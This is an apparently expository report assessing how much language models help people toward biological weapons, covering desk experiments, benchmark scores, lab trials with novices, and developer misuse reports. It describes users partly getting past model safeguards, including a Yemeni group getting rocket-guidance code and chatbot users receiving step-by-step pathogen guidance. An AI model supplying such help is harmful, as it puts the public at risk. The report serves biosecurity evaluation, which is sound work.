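Bleek calls Aum's biological programme the most extensive non-state one uncovered so far, and knows of only one comparable attempt, the 2001 anthrax letters. Much of what people know about Aum comes from prisoners recalling events from some two decades earlier. There are also few state cases, and some of the Soviet and Iraqi evidence comes from programmes that were deceiving outsiders.

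Failed attempts can go unnoticed. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Without that attack, the biological programme might still be unknown, and other groups may have failed without anyone finding out.

If police arrest a capable group in its first month, its unfinished project looks much like the work of an incapable one. Some recorded failures may therefore owe more to policing or luck than to the difficulty of making the weapons. States can also hide successful programmes, as the Soviet Union did for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who thinks most estimates of the biological threat are too high, also says that American intelligence has a poor record of judging such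 programmes.

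## Desk experiments: do language models help people answer and plan?

Most desk experiments give one group of volunteers a language model and internet access, and give a control group internet access only. Both groups answer the same questions or write the same kind of plan.

Questions with known answers are easy to mark, but each tests only a small part of a project. A written plan covers much more, but specialists have to judge whether it would work, because nobody will carry it out.

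### Little or no uplift in 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack. There were 15 teams of three, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. But with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

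OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks of roughly 20 to 30 minutes each, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. People with GPT-4 scored higher on average for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects.

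The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, but no participant's model could browse the web. OpenAI also noticed that people found technical information online more easily than it had expected, so the model had less to add. Walsh considered neither study conclusive, and both are now mainly useful as a record of what early models could do.

### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

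The most widely used test since then is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, some with images, about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. SecureBio designed it to test practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22%. That score is better than it looks because the marking is harsh. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must pick out every true one and no false ones. A blind guess would be right about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues.

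Models overtook the experts in 2025, when the best one beat 94% of them on questions from their own specialties. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 57% in April 2026. Scores have since levelled off, with Mythos 5 at 56% in June and Mythos 5.1 at 58% in September. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%. This reversed their order, so differences of a few points mean very little.

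These scores weaken the argument that models know only textbook facts. Much of the knowledge tested is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which someone could write down but usually hasn't. However, each question already provides the relevant details in words or pictures. In a laboratory, a beginner first has to notice those details and may not know which ones matter.

### Can novices use what the models know?

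In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, using models for every second task. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

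Across all eight sets of tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a somewhat smaller factor. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The control group's accuracy was about 5%, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, equivalent to an accuracy of 18%, or about three and a half times the control group's. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of roughly 12% and 27%. The improvement is large, but novices with models still got most answers wrong.

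| Task set | Novices with models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without models 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without models 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, best model alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone 60.5% |
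| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Novices without models 58.2% |

Four of the eight sets had an expert score, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts worked without models and under tighter time limits. The results don't show how experts would have done with models.

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the main scientific paper for that task, which they suspect removed the advantage of having a model to find it. If so, part of the benefit on the other sets came from faster searching. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

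The small number of participants is a bigger weakness. Ten volunteers produced the results for six of the eight sets, and a different ten might have used the models much better or worse. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Models made people more confident as well as more accurate. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for the control group. Overconfidence does no harm on a test, but in a real project it could lead someone to spend months on a plan with a fatal mistake.

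Almost 90% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hardly slow misuse. That conclusion may be too strong, because many of the questions resemble ones that biologists ask every day, and a model that refused them all would be of little use in their work.

### Why the models did better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who used models.

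Zhang and colleagues think the novices didn't trust the models enough. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more tended to score higher. Checking an answer helps only if the checker can tell a right one from a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a novice keeps 70% of its right answers, rejects the rest, and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. The novice would score 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%, compared with 60% for copying every answer.

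The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who had several models and no way of knowing which would turn out best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they did as well as the average model. They beat every model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found some of that exam's questions posted in full online, which may partly explain this exception.

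If misplaced distrust was the main problem, the measured uplift understates how much the same models could help someone who used them better. People can learn to rely on a good model much faster than they can learn virology. For written answers, a model's own score may therefore be a better guide to how well its users will soon do than current users' scores are.

### Trials with trained scientists

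Developers run their own trials and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. In one trial, described in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for the trial, so refusals shouldn't have hindered anyone.

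The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. One reading of the card's chart puts the overall scores at 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, but *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group. The card includes two control groups, one from an earlier trial, which may explain the difference.

The counts of critical errors are clearer and matter more. Biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. The best procedure still had two. Working alone as an agent, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0. Adding a trained biologist therefore did not improve the average written result here either, though Anthropic ran the agent only five times.

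If all 18 errors are equally likely and independent, those averages give a rough chance of a flawless procedure. With an average of 6.6, the chance of avoiding every error is (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸, or about 0.03%. With 4.3 it is 0.7%, and with 1.8, the level at which Anthropic would have considered the result notable, it would be 15%. The same reduction in errors therefore raises the chance far more when few are left. Every plan in a series of trials could be flawed, and then, after one more improvement of ordinary size, some could be free of critical errors. Someone would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

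Later trials tested whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. In a trial of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to solve a defensive problem in plant disease. Only three of the biologists were specialists in the subject. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With only six pairs, though, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

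Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, using two specialists and three non-specialists. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'. Together, the exercises suggest that a model can largely make up for a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, but they don't show that it can make up for having no training in biology.

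The plans people write for harmful projects with the help of language models are still flawed. In June, Anthropic had five teams of three write such plans with Mythos 5, and every plan had critical gaps. In September, the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemistry experts rated it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

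Ratings that far apart from only three people are hard to interpret. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the world-leading specialists needed for a new type of chemical or biological weapon. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and for not asking an outside organisation to check the conclusion.

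Anthropic is less reassuring about known weapons. It says it can't be fully confident whether these models could significantly help people with basic technical training, but it treats them as if they could. Anthropic's page for a newer model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still describes the models' biological abilities as advanced enough that someone could misuse them to create dangerous weapons.

### Who gains most

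Several results suggest that trained people benefit more from a model than novices do, even though novices have the most room to improve. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained three and a half times as much as students, but this is weak evidence because only the experts had the version that didn't refuse questions. A small trial for Mythos 5 compared seven chemists using the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic found that the model did better scientific work for people who knew more, although non-experts benefited too.

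The most likely reason is that experts can catch a model's mistakes while beginners often can't, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects. Anthropic's testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors into their plans. The model also gave optimistic answers about practical obstacles until someone questioned them.

In a hypothetical example, a model drafts a plan with four fatal errors. A specialist with an 80% chance of catching each error will catch all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while a novice with a 10% chance will catch all four one time in 10,000. If a better model makes only one fatal error, the specialist succeeds 80% of the time and the novice 10%, so the specialist's advantage shrinks from about 4,000-fold to eightfold. Experts may gain more from today's models because those models still make several serious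 mistakes per plan, and novices could catch up quickly as the mistakes become rarer.

However, experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One warned that this impression might be misleading, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Nobody has yet settled the question with a large trial that gives the same model and tasks to novices, trained biologists and specialists.

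### From answers to physical work

A model that could see what a beginner was doing might catch some mistakes the beginner can't. Epoch AI's furniture test offers evidence on this from a harmless task. *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the staff outing where the test began. Researchers laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, gave models the manual and asked in which step each piece first appeared. The best score on the later version, which uses photographs, reached 80%.

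Models seem to do worse with video than with photographs. Researchers at Cornell and other universities tested about two dozen AI systems on multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. People got more than 94% right and the best system about 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The photograph and video tests used different questions and models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a beginner can take a photograph at each step and ask about it, so the better results on photographs may matter more in practice.

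Furniture assembly is also an easy case because all the parts are visible and the manual shows what each stage should look like. In biology, a contaminated sample can look just like a good one, so a photograph would not reveal the problem, and it can go unnoticed until a later test fails.

Desk experiments leave out most of the barriers that stopped past programmes. Participants didn't have to buy materials, keep a secret or hold a team together for years. Written plans can also earn marks for being thorough. OpenAI suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from models writing down details that people had found but not bothered to record.

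Other features of desk experiments could make them understate a model's help. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff with no bonus for a good score, and a determined person might try harder. Participants who write a plan also never see it fail. A real builder could go back to the model with the results and ask what went wrong, and the virology test suggests models are good at answering that kind of question. Finding out whether beginners can benefit from such advice requires laboratory work, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant uplift from models.

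## Laboratory experiments: do language models help novices do the work?

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial is the largest public test of whether models that outscore virologists on written questions also help beginners with physical work.

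### The trial

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Half studied biological subjects, about a third studied other technical subjects, and the rest came from the humanities and elsewhere. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

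The model group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Software blocked AI tools for the other group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of its members admitted occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

All participants attempted the same five tasks. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its published genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and cannot reproduce on its own. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

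| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues had registered the last row in advance as their main measure. Four people with models and five people without them completed all three core tasks.

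The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a test for a difference in either direction. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But because the study tested several tasks, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

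Success rates also don't measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group than in the other group got past each step, except the last step of assembling DNA. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further into them, even though few in either group finished.

### Only nine people finished

If two more people in the model group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's 6.6%. Active Site itself notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

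The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to rates of 1.6% to 17% with models. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold rise, but its results are consistent both with models doubling the chance of success and with models having no effect.

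Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

Specialists had also been too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. People who do this work every day seem to have forgotten how hard it is to begin, or to have assumed that novices would get more help than they did.

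To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial. In simplified form, it treats the chance *p* that a participant succeeds at a task as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* + *c*

Here *a* is the participant's ability, *b* is how easy the task is, and *c* is the effect of access to language models, which is zero for the internet group. The effect can differ between tasks, but the calculation assumes the differences are limited. Results from growing cells, where many people succeeded, therefore influence the estimates for tasks where hardly anyone did.

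Combining the results across tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold gain on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that models help at all. For all three core tasks together, the estimate is a 1.3-fold gain, although fewer people finished all three with models than without. The 1.4-fold figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it assumes that help with one task is evidence of help with another. The participants' conversations with the models give some reason to doubt that, because the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about which DNA to use.

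A 1.4-fold gain could still matter in a long project. In the earlier invented seven-stage project, it would raise the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 70%, and the chance of finishing from 0.8% to 8%. That calculation assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next, which clearly wasn't true in this trial. If success at assembling DNA had been independent of success at producing the virus, which required growing cells first, about four people across both groups would have managed both, but nine did. The same capable people tended to succeed at everything, as one would expect from the risk-chain discussion.

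An average over all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the few who are most likely to finish. Hong and colleagues found no sign that models helped some kinds of people more than others, but they could check this only for growing cells, because the other tasks had too few successes.

### What the trial left out

All participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a list of the necessary materials. They did not have to raise money, order supplies without attracting attention, set up equipment or hide what they were doing. The trial tested explicit and tacit knowledge and held the other barriers in the report's opening table fixed.

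The tasks were also easier to finish than a real project. Participants didn't need the product of one task to start the next, so someone who failed to assemble DNA could still attempt the virus task with DNA the staff supplied. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work too, especially the DNA task. They warn against concluding that even the successful participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

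Other rules made the trial harder than real life. Participants could not study in the evenings, ask anyone a question or post on a forum. The eight weeks amounted to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A determined person could take longer, enrol in a course or find a teacher. Participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, which may motivate people less than a cause they believe in.

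The five people who finished without models used search engines, textbooks and videos, and nobody taught them. The internet gave them enough information to succeed, at least for these simplified tasks. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Scientists usually learn both skills from a mentor.

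Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so videos may have taken the mentor's place. That fits Collins's account, in which people can't learn bodily skills from a written description, though watching someone else evidently helps.

### Bad advice that looked like clumsy hands

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked more closely at the trial's DNA task, and their findings undermine part of the argument that many people drew from the trial. Those people took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, reasoning that the models knew the biology, so the novices must have failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

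Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way of joining them, which needed no laboratory skill. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 finished the task, so 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks to see which pieces they had used. Many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted those requests as correct.

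| People with models, DNA task | Original count | After checking notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Seemed to have a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

Of the 44 failures that seemed to come from poor hand skill, 27 involved an approach that could not have worked even if carried out perfectly. In the other 17, the approach was workable but the person still failed. Lack of practical skill was therefore still a serious obstacle, but a smaller one than the original figures suggested.

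Many of the wrong choices came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and did much worse when a participant's question was vague or badly written. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. People with models made their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right things. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had warned that this would happen to beginners.

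If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the model group, compared with the 16% who actually finished and 18% in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory. The 41% also comes only from the model group, so it doesn't show whether that group chose worse approaches than the internet group.

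Newer models do better on these decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes. In one example, a 2026 model chose both the right DNA and the right method, while a mid-2025 model got both wrong. The newer models also handle poor questions better. Nobody has shown that novices who receive the better advice complete the task more often. But a model can work through the choice of DNA on a computer and check it before any lab work begins. That makes the problem more like software than like growing cells, so models are likely to improve at it quickly.

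The reanalysis also makes the participants' growing doubts about their models look reasonable. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have allowed a model to detect a problem they had missed.

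### Ten employees at Los Alamos

A much smaller trial, at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave more favorable results for models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and half could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

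Three of the five people with the model completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, a difference at least that large in the model's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives the other group's total as three, although its description of the attempts adds up to two. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group's total shows what people could have done on their own.

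The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. In early tests, they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak because they thought beginners would prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model largely avoided that mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

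*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, uses the episode to explain why written tests can mislead. A procedure can be correct on paper and still fail because a novice doesn't know which setting to choose, or what to do when the expected result doesn't appear. A confident mistake about the equipment can waste hours and may tempt someone to improvise unsafely.

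The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, goes further than either trial. It says that in the institute's internal studies, novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. That comparison is essential because the Active Site result showed that some novices succeed without models. The link between heavier use and success doesn't prove that the model was the cause, since persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

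The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a difficult piece of virology, compared with non-experts using the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is close to the fourfold improvement in odds that Zhang and colleagues found in their desk experiment, and well above anything in the Active Site results. The institute also found that models in 2025 struggled to assemble a complete DNA design, a weakness that also appeared in the participants' notebooks.

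### Weeks or years

The trials are relevant to an older dispute about how long it takes to learn laboratory work. Jia and colleagues, scientists at SecureBio, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They draw on about 60 years of combined experience to rank laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
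| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that ordinary people can learn the basics, but they are weaker evidence that someone could learn alone, because most students have teachers, working equipment and classmates to copy.

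Olvera takes the opposite view and stresses the intuition for troubleshooting that comes from years of hands-on work. Equipment drifts out of adjustment, and biological materials spoil at rates that may be unpublished. A person working in secret lacks the colleagues who would notice a problem in an ordinary laboratory and the technicians who would repair the equipment. Olvera also treats basic handling as a barrier, quoting a scientist who called pipetting "mystical, if not lightly feared".

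The Active Site results support Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. Without models or teachers, 78% of the internet group learned to measure small volumes of liquid to within 5%, and 55% learned to grow cells. Measuring a harmless dye is easier than handling a fragile sample, but pipetting can't be very hard to learn if most beginners get it right within a few weeks.

The results on the longer tasks seem to support Olvera's view more, since fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA correctly or produced the virus. However, 156 hours is near the bottom of "weeks to months", so the trial ended before it could show whether most of these people were slow learners or had reached their limit. Some failures also came from wrong choices on paper, which more practice at the bench would not have fixed.

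Both sides agree that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn, but they disagree about whether a dangerous project needs that skill. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, while Olvera expects unfamiliar problems to arise in almost any project. The example of the Soviet virologists who needed five more years of training seems to support Olvera's view, although they were preparing for a large military programme.

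Language models might give novices the judgement they lack. Models now give better troubleshooting advice than most experts on written tests, but they seem to be worse at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and the best agents met only about 41% of the criteria for choosing the next experiment. A one-sentence hint, which an expert could supply but a novice usually couldn't, was often enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge.

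### A trial that could settle it

No one seems to have run a large public trial that repeats the Active Site experiment with 2026 models, or one that compares trained biologists' laboratory work with and without AI. The Active Site trial therefore only partly meets the test set at the start of this report, which requires large trials with current models. It used models without safety filters, but developers have since replaced those models several times.

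Repeating the trial unchanged would be worthwhile, but it would probably not settle the dispute about tacit knowledge. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in completions from 6.6% to 13.2% four times out of five would take about 320 people per group. A trial of the original size could detect a rise from 5% to 25%. But after learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of only 7% for a model group in 2026. They answered before the reanalysis showed how many people had failed because of bad advice.

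A better experiment would last at least six months and include novices, biology graduates, and experienced biologists working outside their speciality. Half of each group would have current models and enough practice to use them well. Everyone would attempt every stage, and anyone who failed one would get fresh materials for the next, so that an early mistake would not hide what they could do later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends separating the stages in this way. It also suggests adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples or missing supplies, to test whether people can work out what has gone wrong. Assessors would record each person's decisions as well as their results, to distinguish wrong choices from poor technique.

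The most informative comparison would be between novices with models and trained biologists without them. If the novices handled the planted problems nearly as well as the biologists, models would be replacing judgement that normally takes years to acquire. If they mastered the routine work but could not solve those problems however much time they had, Olvera would be right about the skill, and the remaining question would be whether a real project needs it. If they could not do the routine work even after six months of good advice, Jia and colleagues would be wrong about how quickly people learn the basics.

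One of the designers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million and says that skilled staff were harder to find than the money. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. The METR article proposes running such trials about every six months and starting now to design trials for experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define. It also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do, because participants take time to learn how to use them and outside developers may need months to build better tools around each new model.

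## Misuse reports and expert forecasts

Nobody has run that trial yet, so people judging the risk today also rely on misuse reports and expert forecasts, which are both weaker evidence than an experiment. Misuse reports cover only the users whom a company or the police noticed, and can't show what those users would have managed without AI. Forecasters can consider every barrier at once, but they have hardly any attacks to learn from.

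### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases that could have supported biological weapons work, and Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The users were all researchers outside the United States, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*.

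| User | Help from Claude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions | None with a grant application, which the safeguards blocked; later, editing of research documents | Accounts banned, but the operator was back within days |
| A researcher studying an animal virus | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Account banned with the plan at an early stage |
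| A customer of a reseller, writing for a state-linked laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | Account banned |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A database of natural toxins and software for designing variants, with a stated medical aim | Account banned |
| A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Account banned |

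Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The same research can lead to vaccines and painkillers, and none of the five cases involved a known weapon. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that scientists working for such states want American models enough to hide where they are, but it doesn't conclude that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

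All five cases involved people who already had scientific training, and at least some had well-equipped laboratories. They mostly used Claude for work that a larger staff could have done, such as drafting applications, analysing data and writing software, which is an example of the performance effect. Anthropic estimates that the help in the second case was limited and mostly clerical, partly because its safeguards had restricted the researcher to its weakest models.

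The five cases don't establish that novices aren't trying. Anthropic designed its biological filters mainly to stop novices from learning to make known weapons, so a novice's questions would often be refused, leaving little to report. The filters let most of the work in the two toxin cases through because the compounds were new and might have become medicines. Anthropic also chose the five cases for being notable, which made a beginner's failed attempt less likely to be included than a state laboratory's work.

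Trained users are also harder to recognise as a threat. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told reporters that users rarely ask outright for a biological weapon and that the danger comes from many small pieces of specialised help (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Some researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they might have misled a company checking its customers even if they had answered honestly about their intent.

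### Rockets, drones and torpedoes

The purpose is much clearer in the six cases of conventional weapons work that Anthropic reported. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the cases, people used Claude to write weapons software or design documents. The other two involved buying restricted goods and gathering intelligence.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

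In Russia, a small freelance team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded it onto real circuit boards. In China, someone whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, and had it criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would.

Anthropic says that the people developing weapons already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The model did the work of programmers and clerks, which lowers the organisation barrier, but it did not remove the need for rockets. The Yemeni group could revise its software in minutes, but had to launch a rocket to find out whether the revision worked, and each failed launch used one up.

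These are the best-documented cases of a language model helping with a physical weapon, but Anthropic is describing its own product and has commercial reasons to publicise some of them. It wants governments to restrict Chinese access to American models, and it markets its safeguards as an advantage over competitors. However, it admits that its safeguards missed some of the work, which a purely promotional report would probably have left out.

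### Questions to chatbots and cases in police files

Other developers have published less about weapons. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. It judged that these users were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities.

Most of what the public knows about dangerous biology questions to ChatGPT comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, hundreds of users had asked how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer, and some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI closed the accounts without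 telling the police, and American law does not generally require companies to report such users. OpenAI says it reports imminent and credible threats. Users made similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

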